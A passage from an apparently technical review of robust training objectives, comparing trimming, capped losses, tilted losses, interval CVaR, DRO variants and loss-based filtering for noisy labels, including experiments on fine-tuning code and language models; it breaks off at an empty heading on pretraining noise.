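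For their binary classification experiments, Hu and colleagues used a grid search, training on half of each data set and using a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. The grid had six strengths for the penalty on the weights, eleven values of k, and values of m from 1 up to k − 1. Trying every whole number m would take about 7,000 training runs on the Monk data, which has 216 training examples, and about 89,000 on Phoneme, which has 2,702. A coarser grid needs far fewer runs, but the reviewer's concern about the amount of computation is reasonable. Hu and colleagues say that the search is practical only for small, simple data sets. For larger ones, they suggest setting m from prior knowledge of the share of outliers, starting with k = n, and lowering k as training accuracy improves.

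### Thresholds from clean examples

If the share of outliers is unknown, Hu and colleagues set AoRR's two loss thresholds directly, using a validation set with trusted labels. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They set aside 10,000 training images with correct labels and gave 20%, 30% or 40% of the other 50,000 a random wrong label. The procedure was:

1. Train with the average loss until the loss on the clean images stops falling. This is the warm-up.
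2. Compute the individual losses on the clean images. Set the upper threshold to their mean plus one standard deviation and the lower threshold to their mean minus two.
3. Continue training with DCA, leaving out training images with losses above the upper threshold, and keep updating both thresholds from the clean images.

The number of training losses above the upper threshold is an estimate of m. The table gives the averages over five runs:

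| Wrong labels among 50,000 | Estimate of m | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,722 | 1,722 |
| 15,000 | 16,431 | 1,431 |
| 20,000 | 21,026 | 1,026 |

The estimates are quite close, but all are too high. In the first case, at least 1,722 of the 40,000 correctly labelled images (4.3%) must have exceeded the threshold, and more if some wrongly labelled images fell below it. These are the correctly labelled images that the model fits worst. The rule would remove images even if every label were right, since some losses normally lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. Hu and colleagues suggest raising the threshold slightly. One could use the clean images to decide how much, by measuring what share of them a given threshold would remove.

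In another experiment, Hu and colleagues held k fixed and increased m. The classification error fell at first, as outliers dropped out, and then rose. A larger m leaves fewer losses in the average, and these are increasingly the small losses of examples that the model already fits. If m is too large, the average excludes the most informative examples.

The procedure removes the need to know m but requires clean data. A set of 10,000 correctly labelled images is large enough to train a digit classifier by itself, and many applications have nothing comparable. As written, the procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it recomputes the losses on the whole clean set after every inner gradient step. It also makes the two approaches to robustness less distinct, because once the thresholds come from separate data, AoRR is close to a capped individual loss whose cap adjusts as training progresses.

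### Minimally tuned algorithms

Antonante and colleagues consider how to choose settings in robotics, where the noise level may be unknown or change over time. Measuring it can require collecting data in a controlled environment, and the alternative is often trial and error. They take two algorithms that need the noise level and adapt both to work without it.

The first, adaptive trimming (ADAPT), fits all the measurements by least squares and sets a threshold at 99% of the largest error. It refits the model to the measurements below the threshold, lowers the threshold to 99% of the largest error among them, and repeats. A rejected measurement can return if its error falls below the current threshold. ADAPT stops when the remaining error is consistent with the known noise level and changes little between iterations.

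The second, graduated non-convexity (GNC), starts with a nearly convex version of truncated least squares and gradually changes it into the original. At each step it computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every measurement, then solves a weighted least-squares problem. It stops when all the weights are 0 or 1.

For the five numbers with a cut-off at an error of 2, GNC starts at 22, where an ordinary search gets stuck. But its first weighted fit moves to 4.69. In the second round it gives the 100 a weight of zero, and the fit eventually settles at 2.5.

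The minimally tuned version of ADAPT decides when to stop without needing a noise level. After each fit, it splits all the errors into two groups, small and large, and it stops when the distance between the groups' centres has settled.

The minimally tuned version of GNC needs only rough upper and lower bounds on the cut-off. It first runs GNC with the upper bound as the cut-off and tests how well the squared errors of the retained measurements match a chi-squared distribution, as they should if the noise is normal. Then it lowers the cut-off to halfway between its current value and the largest retained error, and runs GNC again. It repeats this until the match stops improving, then returns the solution with the best match.

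Both versions still have a few settings, but these depend on the type of application, not the individual data set. Antonante and colleagues timed all four algorithms on three-dimensional pose graph optimisation, which reconstructs a robot's path from measurements of relative position. GNC took 86 seconds and its minimally tuned version 102 seconds, while the two versions of ADAPT took about an hour each. A simple greedy method that removes the worst measurement, refits and never restores a removed measurement took more than nine hours.

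Doing without the noise level added little to the running time. But the chi-squared test relies on normally distributed errors, so this way of choosing the cut-off doesn't directly apply to the hinge or logistic loss.

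## What do the experiments show?

In published experiments, methods that drop or downweight the largest losses usually beat the plain average. They also beat the Huber loss by a wide margin when there are many outliers or the outliers have extreme inputs. But hardly any of these experiments compare trimming with a bounded individual loss, such as the capped hinge loss or Tukey's biweight, so they give little evidence about whether it is better to change the individual loss or how losses are aggregated.

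### AoRR on five small data sets

Hu and colleagues tested AoRR with a linear classifier on five public two-class data sets, to which they added no outliers. The table gives the average test error in percent over ten random splits with the logistic loss. Standard deviations are in brackets for the two closest methods:

| Data set | Test examples | Maximum | Average | Top-k | AoRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
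| Monk | 108 | 22.41 | 20.46 | 16.76 (2.29) | 12.69 (2.34) |
| Australian | 172 | 19.88 | 14.27 | 11.70 (2.82) | 11.42 (1.01) |
| Phoneme | 1,351 | 28.67 | 25.50 | 24.17 (0.89) | 21.95 (0.71) |
| Titanic | 550 | 26.50 | 22.77 | 22.44 (0.84) | 21.69 (0.99) |
| Splice | 794 | 23.57 | 17.25 | 16.12 (0.97) | 15.59 (0.90) |

AoRR has the lowest error every time, but its lead over the top-k average varies a lot. On average, it correctly classifies about 30 more test examples per split on Phoneme, four or five more on Monk, and half an example more on Australian.

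With the hinge loss, AoRR again has the lowest error on all five data sets, though its lead on Australian is only 0.01 points. The choice of individual loss makes little difference to AoRR, whose errors with the two losses differ by 1.08 points on Australian and by less than half a point elsewhere. It matters more for the plain average, whose error on Phoneme falls from 25.50% with the logistic loss to 22.88% with the hinge loss, a larger gain than AoRR's lead over the top-k average. These results show that AoRR works with more than one individual loss, but they don't show that being free to choose the loss improves accuracy.

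It is also unclear how many of the examples AoRR left out were outliers, because a linear classifier that gets more than one in five Phoneme examples wrong also gives large losses to many correctly labeled examples.

### The dispute with the reviewers

Reviewers of Hu and colleagues' conference paper questioned whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. One pointed out that the average or the top-k average was often within one standard error of the best result. Hu and colleagues replied that AoRR should help only when a data set has a significant share of outliers. They cited Monk and Phoneme, where they reported differences from the top-k average of 4.07 and 2.22 points, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.18.

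Those standard deviations were far too small, because the authors had subtracted one method's standard deviation from the other's. As the reviewer explained, the standard deviation of a difference between two independent results is

√(σ₁² + σ₂²),

which gives 3.27 for Monk and 1.14 for Phoneme. The reviewer still agreed that these two differences appeared to be significant.

Each mean is taken over ten splits, so its standard error is the standard deviation divided by √10. If all the results were independent, AoRR's lead over the top-k average would be 6.2 standard errors on Phoneme, 3.9 on Monk, 1.8 on Titanic, 1.3 on Splice and 0.3 on Australian. The splits reuse the same examples, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The evidence that AoRR improves on the top-k average is good on Phoneme and Monk, and weak or absent on the other three data sets.

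Two reviewers also objected to a demonstration on artificial data, which used 200 points in the plane, including one outlier, and set k = 2 for both the top-k average and AoRR. With this k, the top-k average likely averages the outlier's loss with one other, while AoRR with m = 1 drops the outlier. The paper that introduced the top-k average used k = 10 on similar data. The authors answered that they had matched k to the single outlier, and added a plot in which AoRR kept its advantage at other values of k. One of the two reviewers wrote that the reply clarified this concern.

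The journal version contains more such plots and six further cases with 2 to 20 outliers. In each case, Hu and colleagues set m to the exact number of outliers and k to m + 1. They therefore tuned AoRR with information that a user would rarely have, and their choice of k again let the outliers dominate the top-k average.

A reviewer also objected that the maximum loss was an unfair baseline, because the 2016 paper that Hu and colleagues cited for it had already recognised its sensitivity to outliers and proposed a robust variant. The journal version includes that variant. It has a higher error than the plain average on all five data sets with both individual losses, so the best method is still the same.

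The journal version's experiments with AoRR include neither the Huber loss nor the capped hinge loss, so the most important request remains unmet. The Huber loss doesn't apply directly to class labels, but the capped hinge loss would have been easy to include in the same experiment, with one cap to tune instead of k and m. A third reviewer suggested removing outliers based on their inputs alone and then training with the top-k average, but that comparison is also missing.

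### Wrong labels on MNIST

The journal version also tests AoRR on images of handwritten digits with a known share of wrong training labels. The table gives the test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Wrong labels | Average | Top-k | AoRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.69 | 89.71 | 92.42 |
| 30% | 88.71 | 88.73 | 92.26 |
| 40% | 87.77 | 87.62 | 91.87 |

No standard deviation exceeds 0.11 points, so chance cannot explain AoRR's lead. When the share of wrong labels rises from 20% to 40%, AoRR does 0.55 points worse and training on the average loss does 1.92 points worse.

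The result for the average comes from the end of the warm-up, and AoRR continues training from there. The top-k average also continues from there but gains almost nothing, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain the difference between AoRR and the average.

AoRR's access to 10,000 correctly labeled images is a bigger concern. Hu and colleagues used these images to set AoRR's cut-offs, but with the average loss they used them only to decide when to stop training. They did not test adding the clean images to the training data for the average loss, or capping the softmax loss at a level chosen using those images.

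The outliers here are wrong labels, a kind of outlier that the authors had set aside in their reply to the reviewers.

### Tilted losses against robust individual losses

The experiments on tilted losses do include robust individual losses. In one, Li and colleagues predict the biological activity of chemical compounds with linear regression. They replace a share of the training responses with random numbers that have a mean of 5, and measure the root mean squared error on clean test data:

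| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Absolute error | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| STIR | 1.16 | 1.75 | 4.74 |
| Consistent robust regression | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilted loss, t = −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Squared error, good data only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

STIR and consistent robust regression are specialised methods for data with bad responses. With 20% noise, all the robust methods do about equally well. With 40%, the tilted loss is almost as accurate as training on the good data alone, while the Huber fit's error is more than 60% higher.

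A different Huber threshold would probably not have closed this gap. At extreme thresholds, the Huber loss acts like the absolute or the squared error. At 40% noise, the absolute error gives a test error of 1.70 and the squared error gives 2.83; at 80%, both are above 4.7. An intermediate threshold might do slightly better than either, but it is unlikely to approach the tilted loss.

The tilted loss performs best because it gives almost no weight to very large errors, not because it changes how losses are aggregated. With the squared error, it is equivalent to the Welsch loss, which is an individual loss, so the experiment compares a bounded individual loss with unbounded ones. Li and colleagues note that other researchers had used the Welsch loss for robust regression in 2013.

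The noise in this experiment was random, and Li and colleagues caution that the good data can stand out from a majority of outliers only if the outliers have no structure. In a two-dimensional example with large, structured noise, the tilted fit followed the outliers.

The same team also corrupted inputs and responses together. They took 100 training examples from a data set on Californian housing and, in 5% of them, multiplied the inputs by 100 and the responses by 10,000. The test error rose from 0.76 to 163 with the Huber loss and from 0.76 to 139 with the absolute error. With the tilted loss, it was 0.75 with or without the corruption. On a second data set, about abalone, the test error rose to 922 with the Huber loss but stayed at about 2.45 with the tilted loss. These outliers are leverage points, and bounding an example's pull on the prediction does not protect against them.

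### Tilting and noisy image labels

For classification, Li and colleagues trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with some of the training labels replaced at random. The table gives the test accuracy in percent for most of the methods they compared:

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 77.5 | 71.9 | 28.4 |
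| Self-paced learning | 78.4 | 73.3 | 27.2 |
| MentorNet | 79.8 | 73.1 | 31.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 80.5 | 75.0 | 43.3 |
| Tilted loss, t = −2 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 45.5 |
| Average loss, good labels only | 82.8 | 82.0 | 79.2 |

MentorNet uses a second network to choose the weight of each example. Generalised cross-entropy, an individual loss that Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is the most direct comparison here. It scores one point higher than the tilted loss at 20% noise but about two points lower at the higher noise levels. The reported uncertainties are 0.4 or 0.5 points. At 80% noise, every method scores more than 30 points below training on the good labels alone.

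This looks like a contest between the two levels, but the two losses belong to the same family. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, generalised cross-entropy is

(1 − p^q)/q,

with q between 0 and 1. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is −ln p. As shown earlier, minimising a tilted loss with negative t is the same as minimising the sum of 1 − exp(−|t|ℓ), and for ℓ = −ln p this becomes

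1 − exp(|t| ln p) = 1 − p^|t|.

Apart from a constant factor, that is generalised cross-entropy with q = |t|. The tilted loss with t = −2 corresponds to q = 2, which is outside the usual range for generalised cross-entropy. The two-point differences must therefore come from the value of q or from details of training, such as how each method scales its gradients, so they are not evidence that one level is better than the other.

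No change to the loss of individual examples can reproduce the effect of tilting whole groups of examples. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators labelling CIFAR-10, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. Random choices among ten classes are wrong 90% of the time, so about 72% of the labels were wrong. They applied the tilt to each annotator's average loss instead of to the loss of each example. An annotator who labels at random has a high average loss, so all of that person's labels get less weight.

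This gave 82.5% accuracy, the same as training with the careless annotators removed. An earlier method designed for this problem reached 77.7%. The result is the clearest experimental support for the flexibility of aggregate losses, though the method requires knowing who provided each label.

### Interval CVaR against the Huber loss

More recent experiments by You and Liu compare trimming and the Huber loss directly. Their largest experiment repeats a linear regression 50,000 times, each time with 200 examples and 40 inputs. In each repetition, they corrupt 20 examples by setting the response to 200, and in ten of these they also set every input to 10. Interval CVaR, the trimming method, leaves out the largest 15% of losses and the smallest 1%, and the Huber loss has a threshold of 0.5.

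The interval CVaR fits had lower errors than the Huber fits. Filtering out suspicious inputs before training greatly reduced the error of the Huber fits but made little difference to the interval CVaR fits. The best method was the interval CVaR with the absolute error as its individual loss and no filter. Adding a filter to this method increased its error.

No threshold δ could have made the unfiltered Huber loss robust here. The ten bad inputs are about 17 times as long as a typical good one and all point in the same direction. In that direction, they can together pull on the fit about seven times as hard as the other 190 examples combined, whatever the value of δ. After the filter removes such inputs, the remaining bad responses have a limited pull that depends on δ, so tuning the threshold might have narrowed the gap.

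Pensia and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar experiment, where the Huber loss did better than least trimmed squares. You and Liu suggest that the optimisation methods may explain the difference. Pensia and colleagues alternated between trimming and refitting, whereas You and Liu used the difference-of-convex algorithm. If they are right, a comparison between objectives can depend on the algorithm used to find the trimmed fit.

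A second experiment by You and Liu predicts the water resistance of yachts from six measurements, using an exponential model with 184 training and 124 test examples. They replace some training examples with ones whose inputs lie about five standard deviations above the mean and whose responses follow a different formula. The table gives the average absolute error on clean test data:

| Training objective | No outliers | 5% outliers | 10% outliers |
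|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.685 | 12.055 | 13.155 |
| Absolute error | 0.718 | 5.967 | 9.497 |
| Huber loss, δ = 0.5 | 0.689 | 6.464 | 9.436 |
| Interval CVaR, absolute error | 1.258 | 2.227 | 2.347 |
| Interval CVaR, squared error | 1.282 | 2.383 | 2.688 |

With 5% outliers, the interval CVaR has roughly a third of the Huber loss's error, and with 10% about a quarter. But on clean data it has almost twice the Huber loss's error. It leaves out the largest 10% of losses even when there are no outliers. Most yachts in the data have low resistance and a few have very high resistance, so trimming may well remove those few.

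You and Liu fixed all these settings in advance. Tuning would probably help the interval CVaR more than the Huber loss. On clean data, a tuned interval CVaR could trim almost nothing and come close to the ordinary fit. A tuned Huber loss would still lie between the absolute and squared errors, both of which do badly with outliers. The results are reported without standard deviations, so small differences in the table mean little.

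In both experiments, the absolute error gave better results than the squared error inside the interval CVaR when there were outliers. Combining a robust individual loss with trimming therefore worked better than trimming alone.

You and Liu also fit a piecewise linear curve to 1,000 points. A small share of the points come from a different curve and have inputs as high as 1,990, while the ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 1. The smaller the share of outliers, the more extreme their responses. The interval CVaR fit stays close to the true curve, while the ERM, CVaR and Huber fits are all far from it.

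### Quantile selection in SGD

Haddock and colleagues compare their quantile-based SGD mainly with two of its special cases, ordinary SGD and the rule that always uses the example with the smallest loss. In the first experiment, they fit a cubic polynomial to 200 points after adding errors with a standard deviation of 10 to 5% or 10% of the responses. The quantile method recovers the polynomial almost exactly. Ordinary SGD gives a visibly distorted curve, and the smallest-loss rule stops making progress almost at once. The methods rank the same way when the uncorrupted responses also contain a little noise.

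The results for logistic regression are similar. In one test, Haddock and colleagues flip 10% of the labels, all in the same class. The quantile method still correctly classifies every example whose label was not flipped, but ordinary SGD moves the boundary far enough to misclassify some of them.

The experiments also vary q, the fraction of examples that the method keeps, with 10% to 40% of the data corrupted and 100 trials for each setting. The best q is close to the share of good examples, but the effect of choosing a different q depends on the problem. For logistic regression, keeping too few examples does less harm than keeping slightly too many. For the polynomials with heavier corruption, the best q can be slightly above the share of good examples.

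These experiments favour the quantile method in two ways. The minimum rule compares all 200 losses at every step, which makes it especially likely to stall. The plots also show progress per update, although a quantile update here computes 200 losses and an ordinary SGD update uses only one example. Haddock and colleagues count loss evaluations only in a separate experiment on sample size.

### Which comparisons were on equal terms

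The table lists the robust individual losses in each comparison and how the authors set the aggregate method:

| Experiment | Robust individual losses | Settings of the aggregate method |
|---|---|---|
| AoRR, five data sets | None | Tuned on validation data |
| AoRR, MNIST | None | Cut-offs from 10,000 clean images |
| Tilted loss, regression | Huber loss, absolute error | t = −2, after initial trials |
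| Tilted loss, CIFAR-10 | Generalised cross-entropy | t = −2, as for regression |
| Interval CVaR | Huber loss, absolute error | Fixed, trimming at least the true share of outliers |
| Quantile-based SGD | None | q equal to the true share of good examples, plus a sweep |

The experiments on the five small data sets come closest to a fair test, because Hu and colleagues tuned the competing methods on the same validation data. But those experiments compare aggregate losses only with each other. In several other experiments, the aggregate method used a setting that matched the contamination or was chosen with clean data, which a user may not have.

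The missing experiment would compare trimming with a capped loss, using the same model and underlying loss. It would give both methods the same starting points and computing time, and choose the cap and the number of points trimmed, m, on the same validation data. Every best capped fit is also a best trimmed fit for some m, so an exact search over all settings should show little difference between the methods. A practical test would instead show which objective is easier to minimise and whether the cap or m is easier to choose.

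## When does a large loss mark a bad example, and when a valuable one?

A large loss is good evidence of a bad example when bad examples are common and the model fits almost all the good ones. It is weak evidence when many good examples also have large losses, because they belong to a rare group, are hard to predict, or come up before the model has learned much. Capping and trimming both limit an example's influence based on its loss, so in these cases they can suppress good examples along with bad ones.

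### What a cut-off removes

Suppose a share ε of the examples is bad, and a cut-off on the loss removes a share b of the bad examples and a share g of the good ones. The share of removed examples that really are bad is

εb / (εb + (1 − ε)g).

In the AoRR experiment with handwritten digits and 20% wrong labels, the threshold removed at least 4.3% of the correctly labelled images. If it removed every mislabelled image and exactly 4.3% of the correctly labelled ones, 85% of the removed images were mislabelled. With only 2% wrong labels and the same removal rates, 32% of the removed images would be mislabelled.

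A cut-off is more likely to remove some kinds of good example than others. A model that learns mostly from a common group tends to fit a rare group worse, so trimming removes members of the rare group. The fit then moves further away from them and their losses rise, which keeps them out. Correct but unlikely outcomes also have large losses. For example, removing the single "no" from ten outcomes changed the estimated probability of "yes" from an accurate 90% to 100%.

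Some bad examples are worth keeping because they help to find faults in the data. A length of 63.1 among values near 6.3 probably has a misplaced decimal point, and the remedy is to correct it. If a sensor fails only in hot weather, trimming its faulty readings leaves the model with no data for hot days, even though the training loss is very low. A robust fit can help to find such faults, because with either capping or trimming, one can list the examples that no longer influence the fit and inspect them.

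### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) treats large losses in the opposite way. It assumes that future data may contain a different mix of cases from the training data, and minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions Q close to the training distribution:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ].

On a sample, Q is a set of weights that add up to 1. If no weight may exceed 1/k, the worst choice puts 1/k on each of the k largest losses, so the objective is the top-k average. A version called f-DRO instead limits how far Q can be from the training distribution. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group directly, but requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

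DRO is thus the reverse of trimming, which chooses the weights that make the loss smallest.

Suppose that at some point in training, 90 examples from a common group have a loss of 0.1, eight from a rare group have a loss of 3, and two errors have a loss of 10. The table gives each set's share of the total weight in the gradient:

| Objective | Common group | Rare group | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
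| Average | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Average of the top 10 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Tilted, t = −1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| Trimming ten | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Trimming two, or a cap at 5 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0 |
| AoRR, m = 2 and k = 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Tilt of −1 within groups and 1 across them | 33% | 67% | practically 0 |

The top-10 average helps the rare group but also gives the errors ten times their weight in the plain average. Trimming the ten largest losses removes both the errors and the whole rare group. A single tilt cannot both help the rare group and suppress the errors, because its weights either always rise with the loss or always fall.

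AoRR succeeds because m equals the number of errors and the errors have the largest losses. If the errors had a loss of 3, like the rare group, no rule based only on losses could separate the two.

### Using the middle of the ranking

In *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that the largest losses probably come from outliers and the smallest from the majority group, so leaving out both gives minorities more influence. Their method applies AoRR to losses computed after changing each input slightly in the most harmful way. They warn that deleting suspected outliers before training may also remove clean data. AoRR can change its selection during training, but it can also leave out clean data.

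The survival method of Kim and colleagues starts from DRO and reaches the same middle range. Its outer weights limit the effect of an assumed share ε of outliers. Its inner weights then maximize the loss, with each example's inner weight capped at its outer weight divided by α.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the loss has a separate term for each example, this drops the fraction ε of examples with the largest losses and averages the largest fraction α of the remaining losses. That is AoRR with m = εn and k = m + α(n − m). With 1,000 examples, ε = 5% and α = 10%, it drops the 50 largest losses and averages the next 95. They note that their formulation includes DORO, an outlier-robust version of DRO from 2021, as a special case.

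In a simulation with 3,000 training patients, 90% belonged to a majority group and 8% to a minority in which one of the two inputs had the opposite effect. The other 2% were outliers, for whom both effects were reversed and twice as strong. A standard Cox model ranked about 55% of comparable patient pairs correctly in the group where it did worse, compared with nearly 70% for the two-stage method with ε = 5%. With ε = 0, the two-stage method's results fluctuated widely during training, as did f-DRO's.

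Kim and colleagues also looked at subgroups in their METABRIC experiment with altered survival times, and repeated it on FLC, which follows 7,874 residents of a county in Minnesota. The table gives the percentage of correctly ranked pairs in the worst of four subgroups, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | METABRIC | FLC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox | 50.1 | 61.8 |
| Robust Cox | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| f-DRO | 57.4 | 62.6 |
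| Two-stage weights | 61.3 | 63.1 |

On METABRIC, the lead over f-DRO is about three standard errors if the runs are independent. On FLC, the lead is half a point, with standard deviations near four points, so it could easily be due to chance. The two-stage method also gave less accurate survival probabilities on FLC, with an integrated Brier score of 0.119 compared with 0.100 for the standard model.

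A further simulation shows what happens when ε is too large. The training data again contained 8% minority patients and 2% outliers, but with ten inputs. The table gives the percentage of correctly ranked pairs:

| Method | Worst group, 500 patients | Worst group, 1,000 patients | Everyone, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox | 45.6 | 44.9 | 78.2 |
| Two-stage, ε = 0 | 46.9 | 44.1 | 59.2 |
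| Two-stage, ε = 1% | 47.5 | 52.2 | 71.6 |
| Two-stage, ε = 2% | 52.2 | 45.5 | 74.6 |
| Two-stage, ε = 5% | 45.8 | 46.0 | 77.4 |

Increasing ε improved the overall ranking, but at 5% the worst group was ranked about as badly as under the standard model. Its predicted probabilities were still better. At 5%, trimming removes 50 of 1,000 patients. Only 20 are outliers, so at least 30 good patients are lost, and the minority has only 80. The best ε was 2% with 500 patients and 1% with 1,000, but the exact optimum is uncertain because the standard deviations were four to ten points. Even the best results were only slightly above the 50% expected from random ranking.

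### Opposite tilts within and across groups

If the groups are known, a method can compare each example with others in its own group. Li and colleagues first tilt the losses within each group g by τ, and then tilt the results across groups by t:

R_g = (1/τ) log( average of exp(τℓᵢ) over group g ),

J = (1/t) log( Σ (n_g/n) exp(tR_g) ),

where n_g is the size of the group. A negative τ lowers the weight of examples that fit much worse than the rest of their group. A positive t raises the weight of groups that fit badly as a whole. The last row of the table of weights uses this method, assuming that each group contains one of the two errors.

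Li and colleagues tested it on a two-class data set about HIV-1. They reduced the rare class to one example for every 20 of the common class and reshuffled 30% of the labels. They treated the classes as groups and used τ = −2 and t = 50 on the noisy data. The table gives the test accuracy in percent:

| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Rare class, noisy labels | Both classes, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
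| Average loss | 50.3 | 24.0 | 83.1 |
| CVaR (top-k average) | 62.1 | 25.2 | 83.4 |
| Robustly regularised risk | 62.2 | 5.1 | 79.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 50.3 | 32.4 | 84.9 |
| Focal loss | 80.6 | 56.5 | 89.0 |
| HAR | 81.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Opposite tilts | 83.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |

Robustly regularised risk, a form of DRO, improves accuracy on the rare class by 12 points over the average loss when labels are clean, but gets almost every rare example wrong when they are noisy. Reshuffling the labels especially harms the rare class. It keeps the number of rare labels the same, so about 29% of the examples labelled rare are really common, while only 1.4% of those labelled common are really rare. HAR, a more complicated method for data that are both noisy and imbalanced, does slightly better on the rare class than the opposite tilts, but worse overall.

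Generalised cross-entropy is a bounded individual loss, so it shows roughly what capping can do here. It limits the effect of wrong labels but gives the rare class no extra weight. The experiment does not include a bounded loss with a fixed, larger weight on the rare class, which might close much of the gap.

A capped loss with a floor can also imitate AoRR's middle range. In the example with 100 losses, a floor of 1 and a ceiling of 5 would let only the rare group influence training, though a fixed floor may no longer fit the data as the model improves. No change to the individual loss can reproduce the tilt across groups.

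### Networks that memorise wrong labels

A large neural network can memorise its training examples, including the wrong labels, so bad examples may not keep the large losses assumed so far. If the network fits every example perfectly, every loss is zero, and the average, capped, trimmed and negatively tilted objectives all reach their minimum. None of these objectives then rules out the memorising network, so robustness depends on the order in which training fits the examples.

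*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that networks learn clean patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. This is why stopping early can help, and why many methods select examples with small losses early in training.

Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025), in *MANTRA*, measured the losses while fine-tuning language models for code, that is, training already pretrained models further on a specific task. The models learned to summarise Python functions, and random tokens replaced 5% of the training summaries. The table gives the average loss after each number of epochs, or passes through the data:

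| Epoch | CodeBERT, correct | CodeBERT, random | CodeT5+, correct | CodeT5+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 5.36 | 2.14 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 3.42 | 4.61 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 4.45 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 4.00 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

Dropping the examples with the largest CodeT5+ losses after one epoch would have removed mainly correct summaries. From the second epoch on, the random summaries have the larger losses.

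Waiting too long is also risky. In another task, the models classified the purpose of code changes, and some training labels were wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder's loss on the wrong labels fell steadily from the first epoch. CodeLlama's loss on them peaked around the fifth epoch and then fell when 5% or 10% of labels were wrong, but did not peak at 15%. The best time to drop examples therefore depends on the model and the amount of noise, which the user may not know.

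### Dropping examples during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can tolerate a fair amount of label noise without any robust objective. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained three models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with some of the training labels flipped. The table gives their accuracy on clean test data in percent:

| Model | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
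| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Accuracy falls by less than four points with 20% flips but by 9 to 37 points with 40%. The individual figures are erratic. Llama-2 did better with 30% flips than with none, and on a question-answering task its score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but only to 73.9 with 40%.

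Typing errors in the inputs did much less harm. At the 40% level, they changed accuracy on the reviews by less than half a point and raised Qwen2's question-answering score from 68.0 to 69.6. An example can therefore contain visible errors and still be useful for training.

MANTRA, the method of Zhao and colleagues, drops suspicious examples after three epochs for summaries and after five for code changes. It fits a mixture of normal distributions to the losses and removes examples whose losses stay high. The cut-off is therefore neither a fixed loss nor a fixed rank, but depends on how all the losses cluster. In the table, each pair gives the result of ordinary fine-tuning and then of MANTRA. Summaries are scored by BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference text, and classifications by the F1 score in percent:

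| Model | Summaries, no added noise | Summaries, 15% noise | Classification, 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.24 / 18.30 | 17.69 / 18.14 | 56.8 / 56.9 |
| CodeT5+ | 17.71 / 17.51 | 16.86 / 17.77 | 61.3 / 67.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 14.82 / 12.35 | 11.45 / 11.24 | 59.6 / 69.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 14.66 / 14.46 | 13.60 / 14.49 | 58.6 / 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.94 / 12.01 | 2.66 / 9.51 | 44.8 / 52.3 |

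At 15% noise, MANTRA improves nine of the ten results. The exception is CodeLlama's summaries, which are worse with MANTRA at every noise level and lose the most, 2.47 points, without added noise. The classification test set has only 88 examples, so a gain of a few points means a few more correct answers. Qwen2.5-Coder's summaries improve the most, although its losses never separate clearly into two clusters.

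### Filtering single tokens

A language model has a separate loss for each token, so a filter can drop parts of an example. The XTF method from *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) skips any answer token that the original model already predicts with a probability above 95%, which means a loss below about 0.05. It also skips tokens that receive very little attention from the model and tokens that seem unrelated to the task.

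The 95% rule acts on a single loss, while the other two rules compare a token's score with other tokens' scores. XTF scores every token before fine-tuning starts, so memorisation during fine-tuning cannot affect the selection.

Yang and colleagues tested seven models in ten set-ups. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 45.7% on school mathematics problems and from 30.4% to 37.1% on medical questions. A method that selects tokens by changes in their loss reached 40.5% on the mathematics problems and 33.5% on the medical questions. Averaged over three models and both tasks, the 95% rule alone raised accuracy from 30.7% to 34.5%, and all three rules together raised it to 40.1%.

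The tokens that the 95% rule removes have small gradients anyway. If training averages the loss over the remaining tokens, removing the easy ones gives the harder ones more weight, much as a top-k average does, and this may explain part of the gain. In carefully written answers, a large loss often marks something the model has yet to learn, so trimming the largest losses would remove the most useful tokens.

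### Noise in pretraining

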